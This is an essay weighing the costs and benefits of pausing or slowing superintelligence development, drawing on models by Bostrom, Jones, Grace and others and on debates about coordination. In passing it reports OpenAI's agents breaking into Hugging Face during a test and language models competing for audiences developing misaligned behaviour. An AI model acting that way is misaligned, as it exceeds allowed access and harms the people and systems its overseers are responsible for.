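Long waits make most sense when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but meaningfully. If the work barely helps, there is no point in waiting long, and if it helps very quickly, a short wait is enough. In the simplest version of the model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

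#### Too high a price on short delays

The constant 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are not close to death, so a delay of a few years would deprive far fewer of them of the chance of a longer life than the models imply. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so an average of about 1% a year over the next decade is more realistic.

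The difference changes the answer. With a 1% death rate, the best wait in the case just described, where safety work reduces a 20% risk by a tenth each year, rises from eight months to between eight and nine years. The next table returns to the example in which a 20% risk halves every three years. It shows the chance that an average person alive today lives to see superintelligence arrive safely:

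| Delay | Risk of catastrophe | If 2.5% of people die each year | If 1% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| **Six weeks** | 19.5% | Just over 80% | Just over 80% |
| **Two years** | 12.6% | 83% | 86% |
| **Ten years** | 2.0% | 76% | 89% |

At Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year slowdown like Plan A would leave the average person worse off than no delay. At the more realistic rate, the ten-year slowdown is the best of the four choices. A two-year delay is better than no delay at either rate.

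The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than the young and comfortable, who should prefer a later one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date becomes earlier.

#### Whether future generations count

The harm from delay almost disappears for someone who cares equally about people not yet born. A ten-year wait would then take away a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years, while an 18-point cut in the risk of extinction would be an enormous gain. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from this point of view, very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. He leaves this view out of the 2026 paper and says that his results there don't amount to a policy recommendation.

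In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter expects people to quote the paper's surgery comparison in support of acceleration, although the calculation leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem that matters for policy. A reply defends the paper as one part of a larger moral view that needs separate study. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts the paper as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

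The people who decide when to launch AGI may not take future generations into account. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This tolerance for risk could make the easiest kind of coordination, in which companies share their safety methods, less effective. A developer who would accept a 10% risk might use better methods to launch sooner at the same 10% risk.

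### When a pause buys the most

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers have a system capable of AGI that they can study but have not yet released. Under one set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it drops to 13.9% after 3.6 months, 10.5% a year later, and 8.1% after the next five years. Half of that reduction comes in the first 3.6 months.

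A six-week pause at the start of this period would cut a 20% risk by about 2.6 percentage points. The same pause now, with the risk falling at 5% a year, would cut it by about 0.1 points. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year until AGI is built. The best plan in that scenario would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

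This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to slow development today. But Bostrom assumed the rapid early progress and did not measure it, and today's models may already provide some of that progress, as Amodei believes. The strategy also requires developers to stop when they are closest to their goal and most afraid that a rival will reach it first, which they are unlikely to do without an agreement already in place. A system can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

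An agreement also works better if its length depends on evidence. Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to his model and compared the results with a fixed delay. When AGI was five years away, with the risk falling by a tenth each year until then, testing doubled the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. When AGI was already available, with the same rate of progress later in the pause, testing shortened the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People were better off in both cases because they waited longer for systems that failed the tests and released the others sooner. A fixed delay of six weeks or two years can't adjust in this way unless the parties have agreed in advance what would extend it.

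All of these calculations assume that somebody can choose the date. In reality, a partial pause can leave the world worse off than no pause, so the benefit can fall below zero as well as below a threshold. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen:

- Work moves to less careful developers or less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI from civilian companies to the armed forces.
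- A pause comes too early, achieves little, and makes people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Hardware and algorithms improve during the pause, so progress afterwards is sudden.

He also allows that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In the later version of this work, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

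A simple example with the same structure shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI raises everyone's spending by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly spending. Running AI for another year is worthwhile because it raises spending by 10%, while the expected loss is 6% (1% × 6). As people get richer, they value life more relative to money. Once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly spending, the expected loss matches the 10% gain and they should stop.

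If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility, people stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra money declines faster, at another commonly used rate, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4.4% chance. Two people who agree completely about what AI will do can therefore differ sevenfold on how much risk is acceptable.

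This disagreement narrows if AI also improves medicine. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths, because they would then be risking lives to save lives as well as to gain money. Houlden's extension of the model, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds safety work during a pause and growth without AI. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind its table of best pauses, and said that fixing it made pausing the best choice in some additional cases.

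*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can make one collective decision about AI "a big if". In a race, nobody can stop when AI's risks come to outweigh its benefits, because rivals will carry on. Coordination is valuable partly because it makes stopping possible, even for someone who thinks AI is well worth its risks today.

#### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also estimates how much spending the danger justifies. The estimate starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

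US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works. In his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight given to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year.

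By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay that cut the risk by half a percentage point would be worth $50,000 to each American, and a two-year delay that cut it by 7.4 points would be worth $740,000. Few people could pay that much, and the $10 million figure becomes unreliable for large risks because economists get it from choices about much smaller ones, such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay. Still, the gain from even a short delay could be large compared with most of its economic costs. It is harder to know whether the delay would cut the risk by as much as assumed here.

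Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They think an appeal to future generations would be unacceptable in a democracy, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A government therefore doesn't have to decide how much unborn people matter before it pays for inspections or safety research.

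### What survivors do with the future

The formula treats the value at stake, V, as fixed. But some futures without a catastrophe could be far better than others, and coordination may affect which one happens.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. They doubt that most people will come to share the right values, even with superintelligent advisers. People with very different moral views now agree on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants, their aims could diverge.

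They are more hopeful about trade. A rich collector with only a tiny share of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because the collector wants them more than their owners do. A majority might likewise be satisfied with a comfortable civilisation in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority that wants to create as many happy lives as possible, so that each group gets nearly everything it wants.

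Even so, MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value. He had earlier put the figure below 1%. If it is 7.5% and the risk of extinction is 20%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 7.5%, or 6% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk would raise this to 7.5%. Raising the average value of surviving futures to 10%, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 8%.

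On these figures, the terms of an agreement could matter more than how much it reduces the risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. If a race would end with one winner, an agreement that leaves several countries strong enough to bargain could be better for the long run even if it made AI no safer. But an agreement that gave two governments joint control of superintelligence could shut out everyone else. Majority rule has dangers too, because a majority may ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority.

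Trade works badly between groups that each want to use every available resource for a different purpose. It also makes threats possible, because one group could threaten to create whatever another most abhors unless the other gives in. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied this problem closely, although their conclusions depend on it.

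The 5% to 10% figure is a personal judgement, and it makes sense only under moral views that give great weight to what happens across whole galaxies. Someone who shares Bostrom's focus on people alive today would care much more about surviving the next few decades.

A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a problem that could come up sooner. Some people think a great future has to remain recognisably human, and would find one run by AI successors empty. Others think it must differ radically from humanity today, in its values and perhaps in who lives there. Both groups want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, and the contributor grants that they might be able to compromise, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

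## Arguments for trying when success is unlikely, and the objections

People can think coordination would be valuable and still see no point in working for it, because they expect competition to prevent it. The best-known statement of this view is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He uses the name Moloch, after an ancient god of child sacrifice, for any competition that makes everyone give up something they all value.

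### How competition could defeat everyone

In one of Alexander's examples, a colony of rats on an island spend their free time making art while food is plentiful. As their numbers grow and food runs short, rats that give up art to search for food survive more often, until no artists are left. None of the rats wanted this, and any group that went back to making art would die out.

The same process could happen among AI developers even if none of them changed their views. Suppose careless developers start with 10% of the industry, and their size relative to the careful ones grows by 25% a year because they spend nothing on safety. However sincere the careful developers are, the careless ones will have half the industry after about ten years.

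Alexander names four things that restrain competition: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken all of them except coordination. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, but only until robots can pick the coffee. Coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the power, and they would lose that power to a superintelligence. A country can't escape competition by opting out alone, because it still has to compete with countries that didn't.

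His remedy is to build a superintelligence that shares human values and let it end the competition for good. People often cite his essay to support despair about coordination, but it recommends building the technology that advocates of a pause want to delay.

Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* describes a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou that applies Alexander's idea to AI. El and Zou report that misaligned behaviour emerged in language models that competed for audiences.

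Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change the outcome. That depends on how many people share the harm. Suppose 1,000 fish farms share a lake, a filter costs each farm $300 a month, and one farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents would value running the filter at about $51 a month, and so would switch it off. But an executive who risks human extinction endangers eight billion people. Someone who cares about each stranger only a millionth as much as about themselves should still value the world as much as 8,000 of their own lives. A little altruism could therefore do much to restrain AI executives, provided they believe the danger is real.

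Selection in favor of careless developers also takes time. If they need ten years to take over half the industry and the most dangerous period comes within five, the choices of today's leaders still matter a great deal.

### When pessimism causes the failure

In another of Alexander's examples, everyone in an imaginary country gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. They all hate it, but the rules require citizens to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Nobody gains an advantage from the shocks, whereas the rats gained one by giving up art. The system survives only because each citizen expects the others to enforce it.

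Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that AI may be closer to this kind of trap than to an arms race. In her example, building AI costs 1, and a player who builds it alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. The average results for one player are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
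| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, as in any assurance game. On these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 80% likely to do the same. Suppose a respected forecaster puts that chance at 70% and both players believe it. Both will build, and the forecast will look too optimistic. If they had believed a forecast of 90%, both would have held back. After both have built, nobody could easily tell whether they never wanted restraint or built only because they believed the 70% forecast.

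This argument holds only if the game is an assurance game and the players' expectations can change. In Grace's example, the game is not an assurance game if the chance of disaster is below 45%, because a player then gains by building alone. She warns that her numbers are invented and greatly understate how bad extinction is. If a disaster counted as a loss of 100, the threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%.

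A practical test is whether a developer or government would promise restraint if the others did the same and everyone could check that the promises were kept. One that refuses probably prefers the race, and more optimism won't change that. False optimism would also be dangerous, since a player who wrongly trusts its rival gets −10 instead of the −6 it could have had.

Pessimism can also stop people from asking for a policy they want. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* for a moratorium on further training runs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry often liked it. If enough supporters make the same assumption, nobody proposes the policy, which makes it look as though nobody wants it.

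In September 2026, Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thought Amodei's call for pacing was mostly honest but concluded from the American and Chinese reactions that "it ain't happening". Later that month, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI. Neither has agreed to slow down, so his prediction has held so far, but it would have been a poor reason not to start the talks.

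### Technologies that people held back

More broadly, Grace complains that people assume a slowdown is infeasible without looking into it. She says many people who feared AI spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, then dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She wants them to judge both projects by the same standard.

She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or ethical concern. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, without any explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

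Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These cases show that restraint is common, which rebuts the claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Grace is guessing at the economic value of the technologies on her list, and few of them had paying customers on a scale close to AI's. Stronger evidence would be a technology with huge profits and military uses that rival powers gave up for decades without a substitute. None of the treaties and moratoriums discussed earlier is a clear example.

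Her cases also show that restraint can be feasible but unwise. The ban on strep A vaccine trials may have led to many deaths. Public resistance to nuclear power, another technology on her list, probably kept some coal-fired power stations running.

Grace adds that coordination doesn't always require an agreement. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it. If building superintelligence would be bad for whoever built it, spreading good information about the danger might dissuade many developers. Social disapproval could deter some of the others, as it deters people from many things they could easily get away with.

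In 2022 she guessed, with little evidence, that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. Events in 2026 partly tested this guess. Several of those leaders publicly supported a slower pace, but the delays their companies announced by December lasted only weeks. Leaders' opinions seem to matter less than she hoped, at least while their companies compete.

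### Improving very poor odds

Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than Grace in *Death with Dignity*, an essay he published on April Fools' Day in 2022. He left it unclear how much he was joking. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later. He still thought people should do whatever improved the odds.

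Eliezer Yudkowsky measures progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of "dignity". Doubling odds of 1 to 99 raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%. By this measure, people in a nearly hopeless position can still make progress worth caring about.

But the measure can mislead someone choosing between projects. The second improvement raises the chance of survival by about 17 times as much as the first. Someone who can't tell whether humanity's chance of survival is 1% or 50% should therefore favour work that would help if it is 50%, and attempts at coordination may be a good example.

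The argument assumes that survival matters enormously and that the action improves the odds. Yudkowsky tests the second assumption by asking whether the action makes sense in the world as it appears to be. He warns against reasoning that a plan must work because otherwise everyone is doomed. People who reason this way tend to make one convenient assumption after another. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has a 0.8% chance of working. He also rejects lying and other unethical schemes, because they usually fail and destroy the trust that people would need if a real opportunity arose.

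His advice also applies to coordination plans. A proposal that works only if Congress, the Chinese government and every major developer change their minds has the same weakness as a far-fetched technical scheme.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objects to the mood of Yudkowsky's essay. Even granting that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its odds of survival, he finds the talk of dignity depressing and thinks it would make him less effective. The title refers to card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. The disagreement is about motivation, and which framing works better probably varies from person to person.

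### Small chances and small contributions

Most people who work for an agreement will have almost no effect on whether it happens. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this is a bad reason not to contribute. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) discusses the errors that Parfit identified, which include ignoring small chances and small effects.

In a 1981 letter (*Correspondence*), Parfit asked whether a nuclear engineer could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Most of us would say no, even if we would ignore the same chance of killing one person. What matters is the chance multiplied by what is at stake. Suppose one campaigner has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about an agreement that cuts the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that chance is worth 800 lives on average.

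Parfit's reasoning can also count against joining a cause. In one of his examples, it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners. If you join three others, you might claim credit for a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives. But if a fifth person would have taken your place, your joining saves nobody, and you should instead save ten other people whom you could rescue alone. Similarly, if many organisations have already drafted principles for an AI treaty, another one should ask whether its help would make the treaty more likely.

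Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that people shouldn't ignore tiny harms to large numbers of others, but finds Parfit's main arguments for that conclusion highly questionable. Hiller's *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* defends ignoring many small risks in ordinary life, where everything from driving to walking carries some danger.

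#### When tiny probabilities justify anything

Multiplying chances by stakes can lead to absurd results. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to create 10<sup>30</sup> happy lives. If you give the story a chance of one in 10<sup>20</sup>, the expected gain is ten billion lives, so by this reasoning you should pay. In the same way, counting all the people who might ever live can make a wild scheme look better than ordinary work on inspections.

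*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) examines the proposal to ignore any possibility that is improbable enough. This deals with the stranger and solves other problems. For example, someone who believes in never killing an innocent person can still act, even though almost everything they do carries a tiny chance of causing a death.

But such a limit can fail when many people apply it separately. If a million engineers each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Applying the limit to everyone's combined effort avoids this problem. Even the pessimistic estimates of the chance of a strong US–China agreement, 3% to 5%, are far too large to ignore.

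A more serious difficulty is that very small probabilities are hard to estimate, so people may not know whether they are helping. Suppose a campaign has 10 chances in a million of producing an agreement and 8 in a million of provoking a backlash that prevents one. The net gain is 2 in a million, but if either estimate is wrong by a third, the campaign could do more harm than good. A voter also has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but knows which candidate the vote will help.

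### How trying could backfire

Critics of a slowdown most often object that restraint lets someone less careful take the lead. Grace built a model to test this, in which a careful player competes with a reckless one that spends nothing on safety. Without any safety work, AI has a 14% chance of going badly. If the careful player also spends nothing on safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if it puts everything into safety, it always loses. The reckless player has a further 5% chance of spoiling a good outcome.

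The careful player should still choose safety if, as Grace assumes, its rival gets half the benefit of its work. If this sharing halves the 14% risk, the overall chance of a bad outcome is about 12%, compared with 16% if both race. By the same simplified calculation, racing becomes the better choice if less than about a sixth of the benefit reaches the rival. So the objection is strong when a careful developer's methods stay secret or its rivals ignore them, and much weaker when rivals copy them.

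Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests and that the danger of losing it is manageable. Grace points out that whoever seems to be the obstacle may have the most power to help. If the United States would slow down if it didn't fear China, China is in an excellent position to propose a slowdown.

Another objection is that enforcing coordination could lead to tyranny. Alexander sees a trade-off between tyranny and uncoordinated competition, because a single authority could end every race but its leader might be another Stalin. Grace replies that coordination needn't mean a world government, because many local laws and norms can push in the same direction. Racing can also concentrate power, if the winner gains control of superintelligence. But the objection gets stronger as the rules become more intrusive, especially if they restrict research as well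 as hardware.

A pause could also end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Suppose chips become twice as good for the money every two years, and training becomes twice as efficient every year. After a four-year pause, the same budget would buy 64 times as much effective computing power (4 × 16). Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they quadrupled it every year, the 64-fold increase would take three years. A pause might also slow the improvement of chips and training methods, since developers would have less reason to pay for it. But a gradual return works only while everyone obeys the limits, so it doesn't resolve Davidson's worry about a country that breaks them.

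Some people would rather put the effort into technical safety. In a passage Grace quotes, the researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that campaigning to slow AI through regulation would fail and make AI researchers see people who work on safety as enemies. The 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers suggests that many of those researchers share the concern about safety.

Safety research and delay also complement each other. MIRI moved from technical research towards policy and public outreach. A reader commenting on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) supported the change, reasoning that if researchers can't speed up safety work enough, somebody has to slow down capabilities. The same reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical skills would be good at policy. Someone with a rare talent for safety research might well do more good by doing that research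 than by campaigning.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

More evidence could narrow some of these disputes. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts.

| Objection | Disagreement about facts | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|
| **The careless take the lead** | How much safety work rivals would copy | How bad it would be for a rival's values to shape the future |
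| **Enforcement concentrates power** | Whether governments can limit and later dissolve the enforcing body | Whether lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction |
| **A pause ends in a sudden jump** | How fast chips and methods improve during a pause | Very little |
| **Technical safety comes first** | What one more person achieves in each kind of work | Very little |
| **The chance is too small** | Whether anyone can tell if an action helps or harms | How much weight to give a tiny chance of a vast gain |

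The weight people give to future generations affects all five. In a recorded talk, Parfit describes principles that imply it would not be worse if there were no future people, because there would be nobody for whom it was worse. He considers these principles deeply mistaken because of what our successors could achieve over the next billion years, but he grants that they aren't obviously false. Someone who accepts them will be less willing to delay life-saving technology, as the previous section showed.

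### When trying would be a mistake

An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of producing an agreement that cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, for an expected reduction of 0.5 points. If it also has a 10% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by two points, the expected harm is 0.2 points, and the campaign is worthwhile. If the chance of backfiring is 30%, the expected harm rises to 0.6 points and the campaign is a mistake, even though its chance of producing an agreement is still 5%.

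A low chance of success is a reason to favor efforts that do little damage if they fail, such as talks, research on inspections, and promises that take effect only if others join. A careful developer that stops work alone for a long time risks much more, because it could give up a lead that it can't recover.

Even a successful attempt at coordination would be a mistake if it stopped careful developers while reckless ones continued and ignored the careful developers' safety work, if it created an authority nobody could remove, or if it used up the public's patience before a pause could achieve much. If the danger from AI turned out to be very small, a long pause could cause more deaths by delaying medicine than it prevented.

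Grace thinks that even poorly informed regulation would slow AI, because obstructing something is easier than making it work well. She is probably right, but clumsy rules could also obstruct safety research. A law that made it harder to study a model than to sell it would slow the field and leave people less prepared for what came next.
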